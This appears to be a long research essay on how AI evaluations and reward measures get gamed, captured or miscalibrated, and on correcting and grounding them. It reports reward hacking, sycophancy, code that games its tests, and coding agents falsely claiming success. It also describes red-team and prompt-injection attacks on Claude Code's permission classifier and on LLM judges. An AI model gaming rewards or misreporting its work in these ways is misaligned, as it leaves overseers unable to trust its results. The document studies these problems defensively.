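In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, when earlier models had solved under 2 per cent. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, which some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. Epoch said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and admitted that it should have pressed harder for openness.

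OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch was keeping some back for independent checks. The public version of o3 solved about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This does not show that OpenAI trained on the answers, because the two tests used different sets of problems, OpenAI may have allowed the model more computation, and the public model differed from the December one.

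Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused its access. The arrangement still weakened the December result as evidence, because readers could not rule out unintended advantages. For example, developers who can read a test may choose training methods that suit it without copying any questions. Epoch could have prevented much of the doubt by naming the funder at launch and having OpenAI's claim checked on problems OpenAI had never seen.

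Access to a benchmark's data can help a developer even when no answers leak. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Chatbot Arena data. In an experiment, training on such data raised scores on a test drawn from the same kind of conversation by up to 112 per cent of the starting score. The paper attributes the gain to models fitting the arena's peculiarities rather than improving in general. Several of its authors worked for Cohere, which also had a stake because its models compete on the same leaderboard.

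### Choosing what to publish

Chatbot Arena also let companies test models privately and withdraw the scores they did not like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identifies 27 private variants that Meta tested before it released Llama 4.

Publishing only the best of many results inflates a score even if every test is fair. Suppose 27 variants are equally good, and random error gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points above the true value. On the arena's scale, a 20-point lead implies winning about 53 per cent of votes against a rival that is in fact equally good. That lead is small, but it can change the order of closely ranked models.

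Real variants differ in quality, so picking the best one also selects for quality, and trying several versions before a release is normal engineering. The bias comes from using the same votes to choose the winner and report its score. A company can avoid it by testing the chosen model on new votes. It should also state how many variants it tried.

Companies can also choose how to word a single result. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more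 informative. The public statement agreed with the central estimate but concealed how close that estimate was to two.

### Changing the rules and applying them

In April 2025, Meta promoted Llama 4 with a high arena ranking that belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. The arena's operators said Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected, and they changed the policy.

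This change made the comparison fairer, so changing a rule is not capture in itself. The risk is that people with the power to close loopholes can also use it to open them. Anyone judging a revised measure should check whether scores are available under both the old and new rules, and whether the operators announced the change before they knew who would benefit.

A company that decides when its own threshold applies can influence the result without changing any rule. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had set that threshold, gathered the evidence and judged whether its models had crossed it. The disagreement became public because METR could read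 the private evidence and publish a different conclusion.

### When people come to care about the score

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a different problem in *Value Capture*. A person has rich values that are hard to state, joins an institution or uses a product that offers a simple version of them, usually a number, and gradually adopts that version as the goal. For example, someone might buy a step counter to become healthier and end up walking on an injured knee to reach 10,000 steps.

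A researcher under value capture regards a longer list of publications as better work. This differs from capture of a measure, because the researcher need not control the score or intend to cheat. It also differs from responding to an incentive, since a researcher who publishes the same idea five times to keep a job may know that the extra papers are worthless. Ending the reward for long lists could change that researcher's behaviour, but not the behaviour of one who believes a longer list is better work.

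Neth agrees that a simple metric distorts people's values but doubts that this always leaves people worse off, because their true values may be too complicated to use in decisions. A safety team with a refusal rate and a toxicity score can at least compare two versions of a model. Whether the simplification does more good than harm depends on how much the team simplifies.

Value capture particularly threatens the stopping rules that developers use against over-optimisation, because most of these rules need somebody to notice that the results are getting worse while the score rises. A team that has come to think of safety as a high refusal rate will see needless refusals as a helpfulness problem for another team to solve. One precaution is to have people judge samples of output before they see any scores. Nguyen's argument is conceptual and does not establish how common value capture is among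 AI developers.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators with enough access can check several of these decisions at once. Until recently, they often tested only the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the models that broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both arranged for evaluators to work inside the company.

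| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Employee-like" access for six people; the first report covered how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | A set topic for each of four organisations |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information; METR can disclose that it did and whether findings depended on it | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information; Apollo Research and Transluce can explain the effect on their conclusions |
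| Delay | Report published a week after the work ended | OpenAI receives Transluce's report before release; its protocol includes disclosure periods |
| Who grants access | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's staff |

#### METR at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two or three full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

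The estimate depended partly on a measure that Anthropic controlled. Progress was 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's own version of a capability index, but 1.4 times as fast when METR included other developers' models. The gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR published both figures and both explanations, so readers can see how much the result depends on which models are included.

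METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the removed details could help other developers move faster. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the full report but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

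METR had to leave out some evidence for a real commercial reason. It could still state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it omitted, which is much better than an unexplained gap. But readers do lose something, because they have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, though it did neither. A veto still weakens the evidence from a series of published reviews, because a reader cannot tell whether others went unpublished. The terms are better for the METR team that Anthropic now hosts, because Anthropic cannot veto its reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

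#### Assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations. Apollo Research is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire analyses what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

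Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* makes clear that its access is not comparable to that. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and a large number of old records. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

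A bigger restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research's argument for working inside companies was that serious problems can arise in models long before release, and Transluce's public report must omit these models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version, which is more than Anthropic offered the British committee, but the public will not be able to check what the board's committee does with it.

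Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes broader work by six people over four months, covering training, testing and internal use. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report that.

OpenAI also restricts which employees can talk freely with Apollo's team. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that employees are the people who can point out what evaluators have missed. She added that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied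 that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

#### How independent are they?

Anthropic's arrangement looks stronger than OpenAI's on access. They differ less on redaction, since both companies can withhold evidence and let evaluators disclose that it was withheld. Both also help to define what a good evaluator is. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among its criteria, including that evaluators should hold no equity in the company. OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) notes that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before publication. A delay can protect users while a dangerous flaw remains unfixed, but without a time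 limit it can also keep a finding out of a release decision.

In September, a month before Anthropic announced the METR team, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be a real check because some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, it is small, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR itself had disclosed the social ties.

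METR has criticised Anthropic despite these ties. It rejected the evidence in one risk report and disputed whether models had crossed a threshold in another. However, it agreed each time that the risk was low, so nobody has yet seen how the arrangement works when an evaluator concludes that a profitable model is too dangerous to use. Gyges's point about authority also stands, because METR can publish a warning but cannot stop a release or require Anthropic to keep giving it access.

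Access also does not make up for a poor method. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled ways to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. She therefore wants companies to publish evidence that other researchers can examine, not only an evaluator's verdict. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

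Where evidence has to stay secret, a second evaluator could examine it under the same confidentiality rules and publish a separate verdict. A common procedure across companies would also help, because no single company would then set all the terms. METR tried a version of this in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* includes one redaction statement covering all four companies. Except where the report notes otherwise, none of them removed anything important to its conclusions.

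## Adversarial calibration

The term "adversarial calibration" has no settled meaning. Here it is a procedure for finding and correcting a measure's errors, which makes it broader than calibration in forecasting. It has five steps:

1. Search for outputs that score well but are bad, or score badly but are good. Testers can write them, or a developer can train a model to produce them.
2. Label each case using people or tests that don't depend on the measure.
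3. Correct the measure, usually by retraining it with the labelled cases.
4. Test it on attacks that the people who corrected it have never seen, and check that it still scores ordinary cases properly.
5. Search again once the trained model has changed, because the model now produces different outputs.

The fifth step is necessary because training is a search for errors in the measure. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes this as a game between two players. One fits a reward model to all the human data collected so far. The other trains a model to get the highest reward, and this model acts as the adversary because it finds the biggest exploit. People can then label that model's outputs for the next round.

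Some corrections need no retraining, such as the rule that gives every paraphrase of a harmful post the highest score in its class.

### Labelling the cases

Labels need extra care at this stage because a search for disagreements between a measure and its labellers also collects the labellers' mistakes. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 2 per cent of replies, a human labeller is wrong about 5 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree about 6.8 per cent of replies, and the labeller is wrong in 72 per cent of those disagreements (4.9 of the 6.8 percentage points). Retraining the classifier on the labeller's answers to these replies would make it worse.

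A second rater helps a lot. If the developer keeps only cases where two such raters both contradict the classifier, 88 per cent are real classifier errors, assuming the raters make mistakes independently. But two people who are both impressed by confident prose will tend to approve the same wrong answers.

### Adversarial training of reward models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated most of the procedure. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models: the one under attack, R₁, and another that provides a second opinion, R₂. They train an adversary to write replies that R₁ likes and R₂ dislikes. For a reply y to a prompt x, the adversary's reward is

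R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y)

as long as R₁ scores the reply above the average for ordinary replies to that prompt. Otherwise the adversary gets a much lower reward. The team tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ at 10, a reply that scores 2 on R₁ and −1 on R₂ earns 12, while a reply that scores 3 on both earns −27. The adversary therefore has little reason to write replies that are actually good.

The team keeps only replies on which the two models disagree far more than usual. It pairs each with an ordinary reply that R₁ scored above average, and marks the ordinary reply as better. It adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and trains a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the adversary could no longer find successful attacks.

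The method labels these pairs without human input by treating strong disagreement as evidence that a reply is bad. Bukharin and colleagues tested this assumption using a third reward model in place of human judgement. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70 among the adversary's replies and −0.05 among ordinary replies. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning when it is strong, but mostly noise when it is small.

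Human annotators also checked 50 attacks on each of three leading reward models. They confirmed 100 per cent of the errors in one model, 83 per cent in another and 79 per cent in the third. One model gave high scores to replies that only repeated the prompt, and another to replies without punctuation. If the training pairs were no more accurate than the weakest of these results, people would not support about a fifth of the labels. The method also misses any bad reply that both reward models score highly.

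With real preference data, a chat model trained with a corrected reward model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained with a conventional reward model. In the simulated setting, however, the best quality reached rose only slightly. The main benefit is that a developer can train for longer before over-optimisation sets in, which is useful when they can't tell exactly when to stop.

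The whole process took 672 hours of GPU time, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made results worse, possibly because the pairs were too similar to one another.

### Attacks that the training did not include

After one adversary stops finding errors, a different adversary may still find some. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained a small reward model against several kinds of manipulation at once, then attacked it with those kinds and one other. An attack of the first three kinds below succeeded if an edited bad reply outscored a good one. An attack of the last kind succeeded if adding an unrelated sentence raised a good reply's score.

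| Manipulation | Included in training | Success against ordinary model | Success against trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and simple word edits | Yes | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Word swaps guided by the model's internals | Yes | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Natural-sounding word swaps | No | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Unrelated sentences | Yes | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The training helped much less against natural-sounding swaps, which it had not included, though it did raise the average number of editing rounds those attacks took from 49 to 83. The attackers could use up to 512 rounds, and Tamber and colleagues warn that a smaller budget can make a model look more robust than it is. A reported success rate therefore means little unless the evaluator also says how hard the attackers tried.

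The training also produced slightly better chat models. An LLM judge preferred the model trained with the corrected reward model in 46.3 per cent of comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary reward model in 42.6 per cent. The rest were ties.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model as it is and add a second check. They train a "Hacker" to exploit the reward model and an "Auditor" to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activity. When they later train a chat model, they multiply each reward by a power of A, the Auditor's confidence that the reply is genuine:

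adjusted reward = R × A^γ

In one test, confidence averaged 0.89 for genuine replies and 0.21 for exploitative ones. With γ at 2, a reply with a confidence of 0.89 keeps 79 per cent of its reward, and one with a confidence of 0.21 keeps about 4 per cent.

The team compared this with two ways of retraining the reward model. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Defence | Sycophantic replies | Code that games its tests |
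|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Retraining on the Hacker's exploits | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |
| Model before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |

Beigi and colleagues argue that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that the chat model can eventually get around, while the Auditor checks every reply. But the Auditor doesn't change during this training either, so with enough training a chat model might learn to fool it. An Auditor trained on sycophancy was good at detecting needlessly long replies, but detection transferred poorly between gamed code and either of these problems, with scores of only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

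*HARVE* (2026) tests eight reward models on 1,203 pairs of good and exploitative replies and finds severe failures in some categories. It then edits the last part of the reward model, which turns internal features into a score, so that features typical of exploits count for less. This edit worked better than the fine-tuning methods in the comparison. It also requires no retraining, which makes it easier to repeat often, but the developer still needs examples of each exploit.

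### Apollo Research's test of a permission classifier

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode had stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did, and Anthropic hired Apollo Research to attack it in a two-week test. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones, with advice on strengthening the classifier. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment it protects, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on separate attacks that Anthropic never had access to.

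On that separate set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but now missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

The result on the separate set is better evidence, because Anthropic could have fitted its changes to the attacks it had seen. It also shows that a repair can make a classifier miss attacks it used to catch. If the old classifier missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the new one would catch about 60 of those but miss about 18 that the old one caught. A developer who retested only the earlier misses would not notice these 18.

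Anthropic points out that these attacks were more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted, so 7 per cent is not the miss rate in ordinary use. Its published results also don't include how many harmless actions the new version blocked, which matters because a classifier can miss fewer attacks by blocking more actions of every kind.

Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions planted in websites and files could hijack Claude in auto mode. It ran 72 scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, ten times on each of three models, and none of the attacks succeeded. This is limited evidence for the classifier, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 per cent without auto mode. The testers had also tuned the attacks to an older model, and attacks tuned to the newer ones might have succeeded more often.

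### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

Even a corrected judge makes mistakes. If a developer knows how often, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 can remove their average effect from an overall rate. Sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless replies that it clears:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

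Suppose the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 and it flags 20 per cent of replies. The true rate of harmful replies is then (0.2 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8, or 12.5 per cent. The judge correctly flags nine tenths of the harmful replies, which is 11.25 per cent of all replies, and wrongly flags a tenth of the harmless ones, which is another 8.75 per cent.

Now suppose that a developer trains a model against this judge, and the model learns to write harmful replies that the judge often misses. Sensitivity falls to 0.5, but the model is as harmful as before:

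| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Observed rate | 20% | 15% |
| Corrected with the old error rates | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| Corrected with the new error rates | 12.5% | 12.5% |

If the developer corrects the score using the old error rates, harm appears to have halved although nothing has improved. The raw score falls by only a quarter, so the outdated correction exaggerates the false progress. The developer can avoid this by having people label a fresh sample of the new model's replies and using those labels to remeasure the judge's errors.

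That sample has to be representative. The errors a red team finds help repair a judge, but deliberately difficult cases don't show how often the judge errs on ordinary ones.

An impossible result can also reveal outdated error rates. With the judge's published error rates, the formula turns the highest unsafe rate on the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark into −42 per cent.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how much can depend on the assumption of constant error rates. The study used GPT-5.4 to classify pairs of comments from different reviewers as similar or not. It measured sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) on 164 labelled pairs, then used these rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs, on the stated assumption that the rates were the same throughout.

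#### How many labels the correction needs

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate the uncertainty in a corrected rate. In the example above, suppose the developer measured the judge's errors on 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies. Even with unlimited judged replies, the 95 per cent interval around 12.5 per cent would run from roughly 6 to 19 per cent. Using 160 harmless and 40 harmful replies instead would narrow it to about 7 to 18 per cent, because most replies are harmless and the judge's error rate on them has more effect on the corrected rate.

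The developer might get a more precise estimate without the judge, by having people label 200 randomly chosen replies and using their verdicts directly. The interval would then be about 8 to 17 per cent. According to Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 gives a more precise result than the same number of direct human labels only when the true rate is between about 17 and 83 per cent. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat human labels, though one judge was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

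A judge is more attractive when a developer can reuse the same labels for many tests. But reusing them works only while the judge's error rates stay the same, and training against the judge tends to change those rates.

#### Comparing two models

Reusing one set of error rates is also risky when comparing models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a test on biology questions in which Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. The 95 per cent interval for the corrected gap ran from 19 to 49 points behind, which excluded Gemma's true lead.

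The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by this number, so a small value magnifies any mistake. Fiedler recommends reporting the number for each model, along with the difference between models. A method that used separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, which is still too much. With a judge this poor, the sensible response is to make a weaker claim or find a better judge.

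A judge's errors can also differ between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues note that jailbreaks made of garbled text may confuse a model into writing nonsense that judges mistake for a successful attack. Evaluators who compare jailbreaks should therefore check the judge's errors on each one.

### Collecting labels where feedback is unreliable

Developers could use fewer labels by collecting them only where ordinary feedback is likely to mislead. Gaikwad (2025) claims in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* that a "calibration oracle", which flags exactly those cases, overcomes a basic limit on learning from feedback.

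In Gaikwad's model, feedback is biased in a share α of cases, where raters favour the better answer with probability ½ + ε or ½ − ε. The learner has to find out which. Write γ for the value lost by guessing wrong and η for the loss that the developer will accept. Without the oracle, the learner needs at least

log(γ/4η) / (4αε · atanh(2ε))

queries. With it, this many are enough:

log(γ/η) / (2αε²)

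Suppose 5 per cent of cases are biased, ε is 0.1, and the developer accepts a hundredth of the possible loss. By the formulas, the developer needs at least 794 queries without the oracle, and about 4,600 are enough with it. These bounds don't show that the oracle saves queries, because the developer may need more than 794 without it and fewer than 4,600 with it. For small ε, both bounds also grow in proportion to 1/(αε²).

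The oracle can still save human work. Gaikwad's second formula counts every case the learner looks at, but people would label only the flagged ones, which are one in 20, or about 230 of the 4,600. If the oracle recognised only half the biased cases, the learner would have to look through twice as many cases.

A more serious problem is that a flag doesn't show which answer is right. Suppose raters choose answer A over answer B 60 per cent of the time. A could be better, with raters right 60 per cent of the time, or B could be better, with raters right only 40 per cent of the time. More votes from the same raters can't distinguish these situations. Gaikwad's proof uses a majority vote to do so, which works only if somebody already knows which votes are correct.

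The working paper describes simulations of the idea but reports no results. Flagging unreliable cases still makes sense if the developer sends them to a better source of labels, such as an expert or a test of what actually happened.

### Probabilities instead of pass or fail

A pass result does not show how narrowly the work passed. Suppose an agent's work passes if the estimated chance that it is beneficial is at least 50 per cent. If one agent's work always gets 90 per cent and another's always gets 55, both have perfect pass rates, but the expected share of harmful work is 10 per cent for the first and 45 per cent for the second. An agent's scores could fall from 90 to 55 per cent without any of its work failing.

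Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a simulation called SWARM that keeps probabilistic scores. In a companion case study they report, an agent repeatedly modified itself to cut costs. It kept passing every pass-or-fail test while the quality of its work fell, but the decline showed in the probabilistic scores.

That is a good reason to record the underlying score, but SWARM's probabilities are not measured frequencies. The simulation combines task progress, rework, problems found by checkers and the other party's engagement into a number v between −1 and 1. Task progress counts for 40 per cent and each of the others for 20. It then calculates

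p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v))

Aiersilan and Savitt chose the default weights by judgement, without data from any particular use. Even perfect work (v = 1) gets a p of only 0.88, so the simulated chance of harm is never below 12 per cent. An agent could also raise its score by increasing engagement without doing better work. Before relying on such probabilities, a developer should audit a random sample of the work and compare the probabilities with the results, for example using the Brier score.

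### Private and rotating test items

Each correction changes the measure that the next round of training optimizes. A model that can no longer gain reward by leaving out punctuation may learn to exploit another feature that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore need test items that are kept out of training and hidden from the people who correct the measure.

Private items wear out. Once a developer uses them to make a correction, they become training data and can't test that correction fairly.

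Evaluators can replace some of the items in each round and keep the rest for comparison. New items may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the evaluator should also run the uncorrected measure on them. Suppose an old classifier misses 12 per cent of attacks in both the old and new sets, while the corrected version misses 3 per cent of the old attacks and 9 per cent of the new ones. The two sets were equally hard for the old classifier, so the correction lowers the miss rate on new attacks by about three percentage points. It lowers the rate on old attacks by nine points, and the extra six probably come from fitting the old set.

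Changing who writes the items also helps. A team that has always tested a reward model with typos may write hundreds of new typos and never try a natural-sounding change of wording.

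## Grounding a measure in outside evidence

Correcting a judge makes it harder to fool, but its input may still include little beyond what the scored system wrote. Grounding adds outside evidence, such as whether a file still exists or whether a customer returned a product.

### Five kinds of evidence

Some evidence is much easier for a system to influence than other evidence. This table runs from the easiest to the hardest:

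| Evidence | How the scored system could influence it |
|---|---|
| Its own account | Write something false |
| A judge's impression | Write something persuasive |
| Cited records | Cite only the favourable ones |
| The checked state of an environment | Reach the required state by a shortcut |
| Outcomes observed later | Change what people notice or report |

The order depends on access. If an agent can edit a log, the log is no better than the agent's own account.

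Financial auditors rank evidence in a similar way. *AS 1105*, a standard from the US audit regulator PCAOB, treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company. Questioning the company's staff is not enough by itself, and collecting more evidence of the same type does not make up for poor quality. By the same reasoning, an evaluator gains little by repeatedly asking an agent whether it has finished.

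Agents' own accounts of their work are often wrong. In *EnvOpt* (2026), one agent said it had delivered some audio clips when the delivery tool had just rejected its request. In *RUIBench* (2026), which tested coding agents on controlling robots, Claude Code claimed success in 82.1 per cent of its failed attempts, and Codex in 70.9 per cent. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed command-line tasks. In 35 of them the agent wrote a final report, and each time it claimed to have verified all the requirements.

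Giving a judge better records may not help. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), an LLM judge that read only the transcripts missed 12 of 27 safety violations that fixed rules had caught. When it was also given the full server logs, it still missed the same 12.

*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) compares several kinds of evidence on the same work. Agents built on seven models had 30 seconds to copy a file to another storage site or delete it from every site. A separate program, which the agents could not influence, checked the storage every three seconds until the deadline. It found that 23 of 56 copies and 16 of 56 deletions failed.

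| Evidence for accepting the work | Failed copies accepted | Failed deletions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 21 of 23 | 12 of 16 |
| No errors or health alarms | 14 of 23 | 11 of 16 |
| LLM judge reading the transcript | 0 of 23 | 0 of 16 |
| One check of the storage when the agent reported | 1 of 23 | 9 of 16 |
| Repeated checks until the deadline | 0 of 23 | 0 of 16 |

The zeros in the last row are true by definition, because the researchers used those checks to decide which attempts had failed. The judge got its zeros by accepting very few attempts, and it did not accept 20 of the 33 successful copies or any of the 40 successful deletions. The single check of the storage was hard for an agent to influence but still accepted more than half of the failed deletions, so evidence that is hard to influence can still be inaccurate.

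#### Who could alter a record, and what it covers

The company that runs a system may also be able to change the evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade evidence by the strongest party that could not have altered it undetected. An agent's own account gets the lowest grade, because even the agent could have falsified it. Logs get the next grade up if the provider can edit them but the agent cannot. The top two grades require an outside witness to hold a digital fingerprint of each record, or secure hardware to certify how the record was made.

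A record that nobody can alter may still omit what matters. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite measurements of 298 web pages whose contents had changed. Of these, 294 had the same number of bytes as before, so checking their size would have missed the change. Orzechowski and colleagues' check on copied files has this weakness, because it compares the number of bytes and not the contents.

### Verified harm

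Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, show how much a model's judgment of harm can differ from a human reader's judgment of the same replies. They used a group of small models to write 225 attacks on each of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The attacks asked for instructions for explosives, a phishing email or help with hacking. Claude judged GPT-4o's replies, and GPT-4o judged Claude's. One of the researchers then read every reply that a judge had counted as a successful attack, and counted it as harmful only if it gave concrete steps that someone could carry out.

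| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful according to the judge | 137 (60.9%) | 90 (40.0%) |
| Verified as actionable harm | 103 (45.8%) | 0 (0.0%) |

The judge of Claude's replies often gave credit for following the requested format, even when Claude refused. A refusal that used the attacker's requested headings could therefore count as a successful attack.

The attacking models also used this faulty score to improve their attacks, keeping the highest-scoring attempts and building on them. Their success rate against Claude rose from 6.7 per cent early in the run to 46.7 per cent later, but none of those successes contained actionable harm.

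Checking only one of the two models would not have revealed the problem. About 75 per cent of the judged successes against GPT-4o were real. A developer who applied that share to Claude would estimate a harm rate of 30 per cent, although the reader found no real successes against it.

The exact rates are uncertain. One person made each decision once and did not log it, so nobody can measure how often a second reader would have agreed. The reader also skipped replies that the judges had scored as failures, and so may have missed some harmful ones. Both models are now out of date. The large gap between them is better supported, because three automated graders using StrongREJECT's published marking scheme also found it. Two of the graders scored every reply. One rated 42.7 per cent of GPT-4o's replies harmful and 11.6 per cent of Claude's, and the other rated 44.0 and 4.9 per cent harmful.

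Checking a reply for usable steps still means judging text, though the judgement is narrower than rating how fully the model complied. With software, testers can go further and run what the model wrote. In a second experiment, Riegler and colleagues had a small model look for nine flaws planted in a program. Without hand-built tools, the model scored two out of nine on citing the right lines, but zero on writing inputs that made the program crash.

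### Ratings after the consequences

A user who is satisfied with a chatbot's advice may not yet know whether it was good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a method they call hindsight simulation, in which they trained chatbots on ratings that simulated users gave after seeing the results of their choices.

In the main setting, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products. The chatbot can see every feature, but the customer has to ask. A language model plays the customer, talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. With ordinary feedback, the simulated customer rates the conversation right after deciding. With hindsight feedback, it first learns more about the result, such as whether the television it bought has the 8K screen it needed.

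The researchers also calculated a true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that does not meet the customer's requirement scores −1. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when the cheapest suitable option was $1,000 scores 0.67.

The researchers then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement, made a choice and rated the service before and after learning the result. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers used these returns to measure regret.

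| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost equal, so a developer who collected only those could not have told which chatbot was misleading its customers. But participants were not spending their own money on things they needed, and real buyers might have questioned the chatbot more closely.

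#### Do simulated consequences count as grounding?

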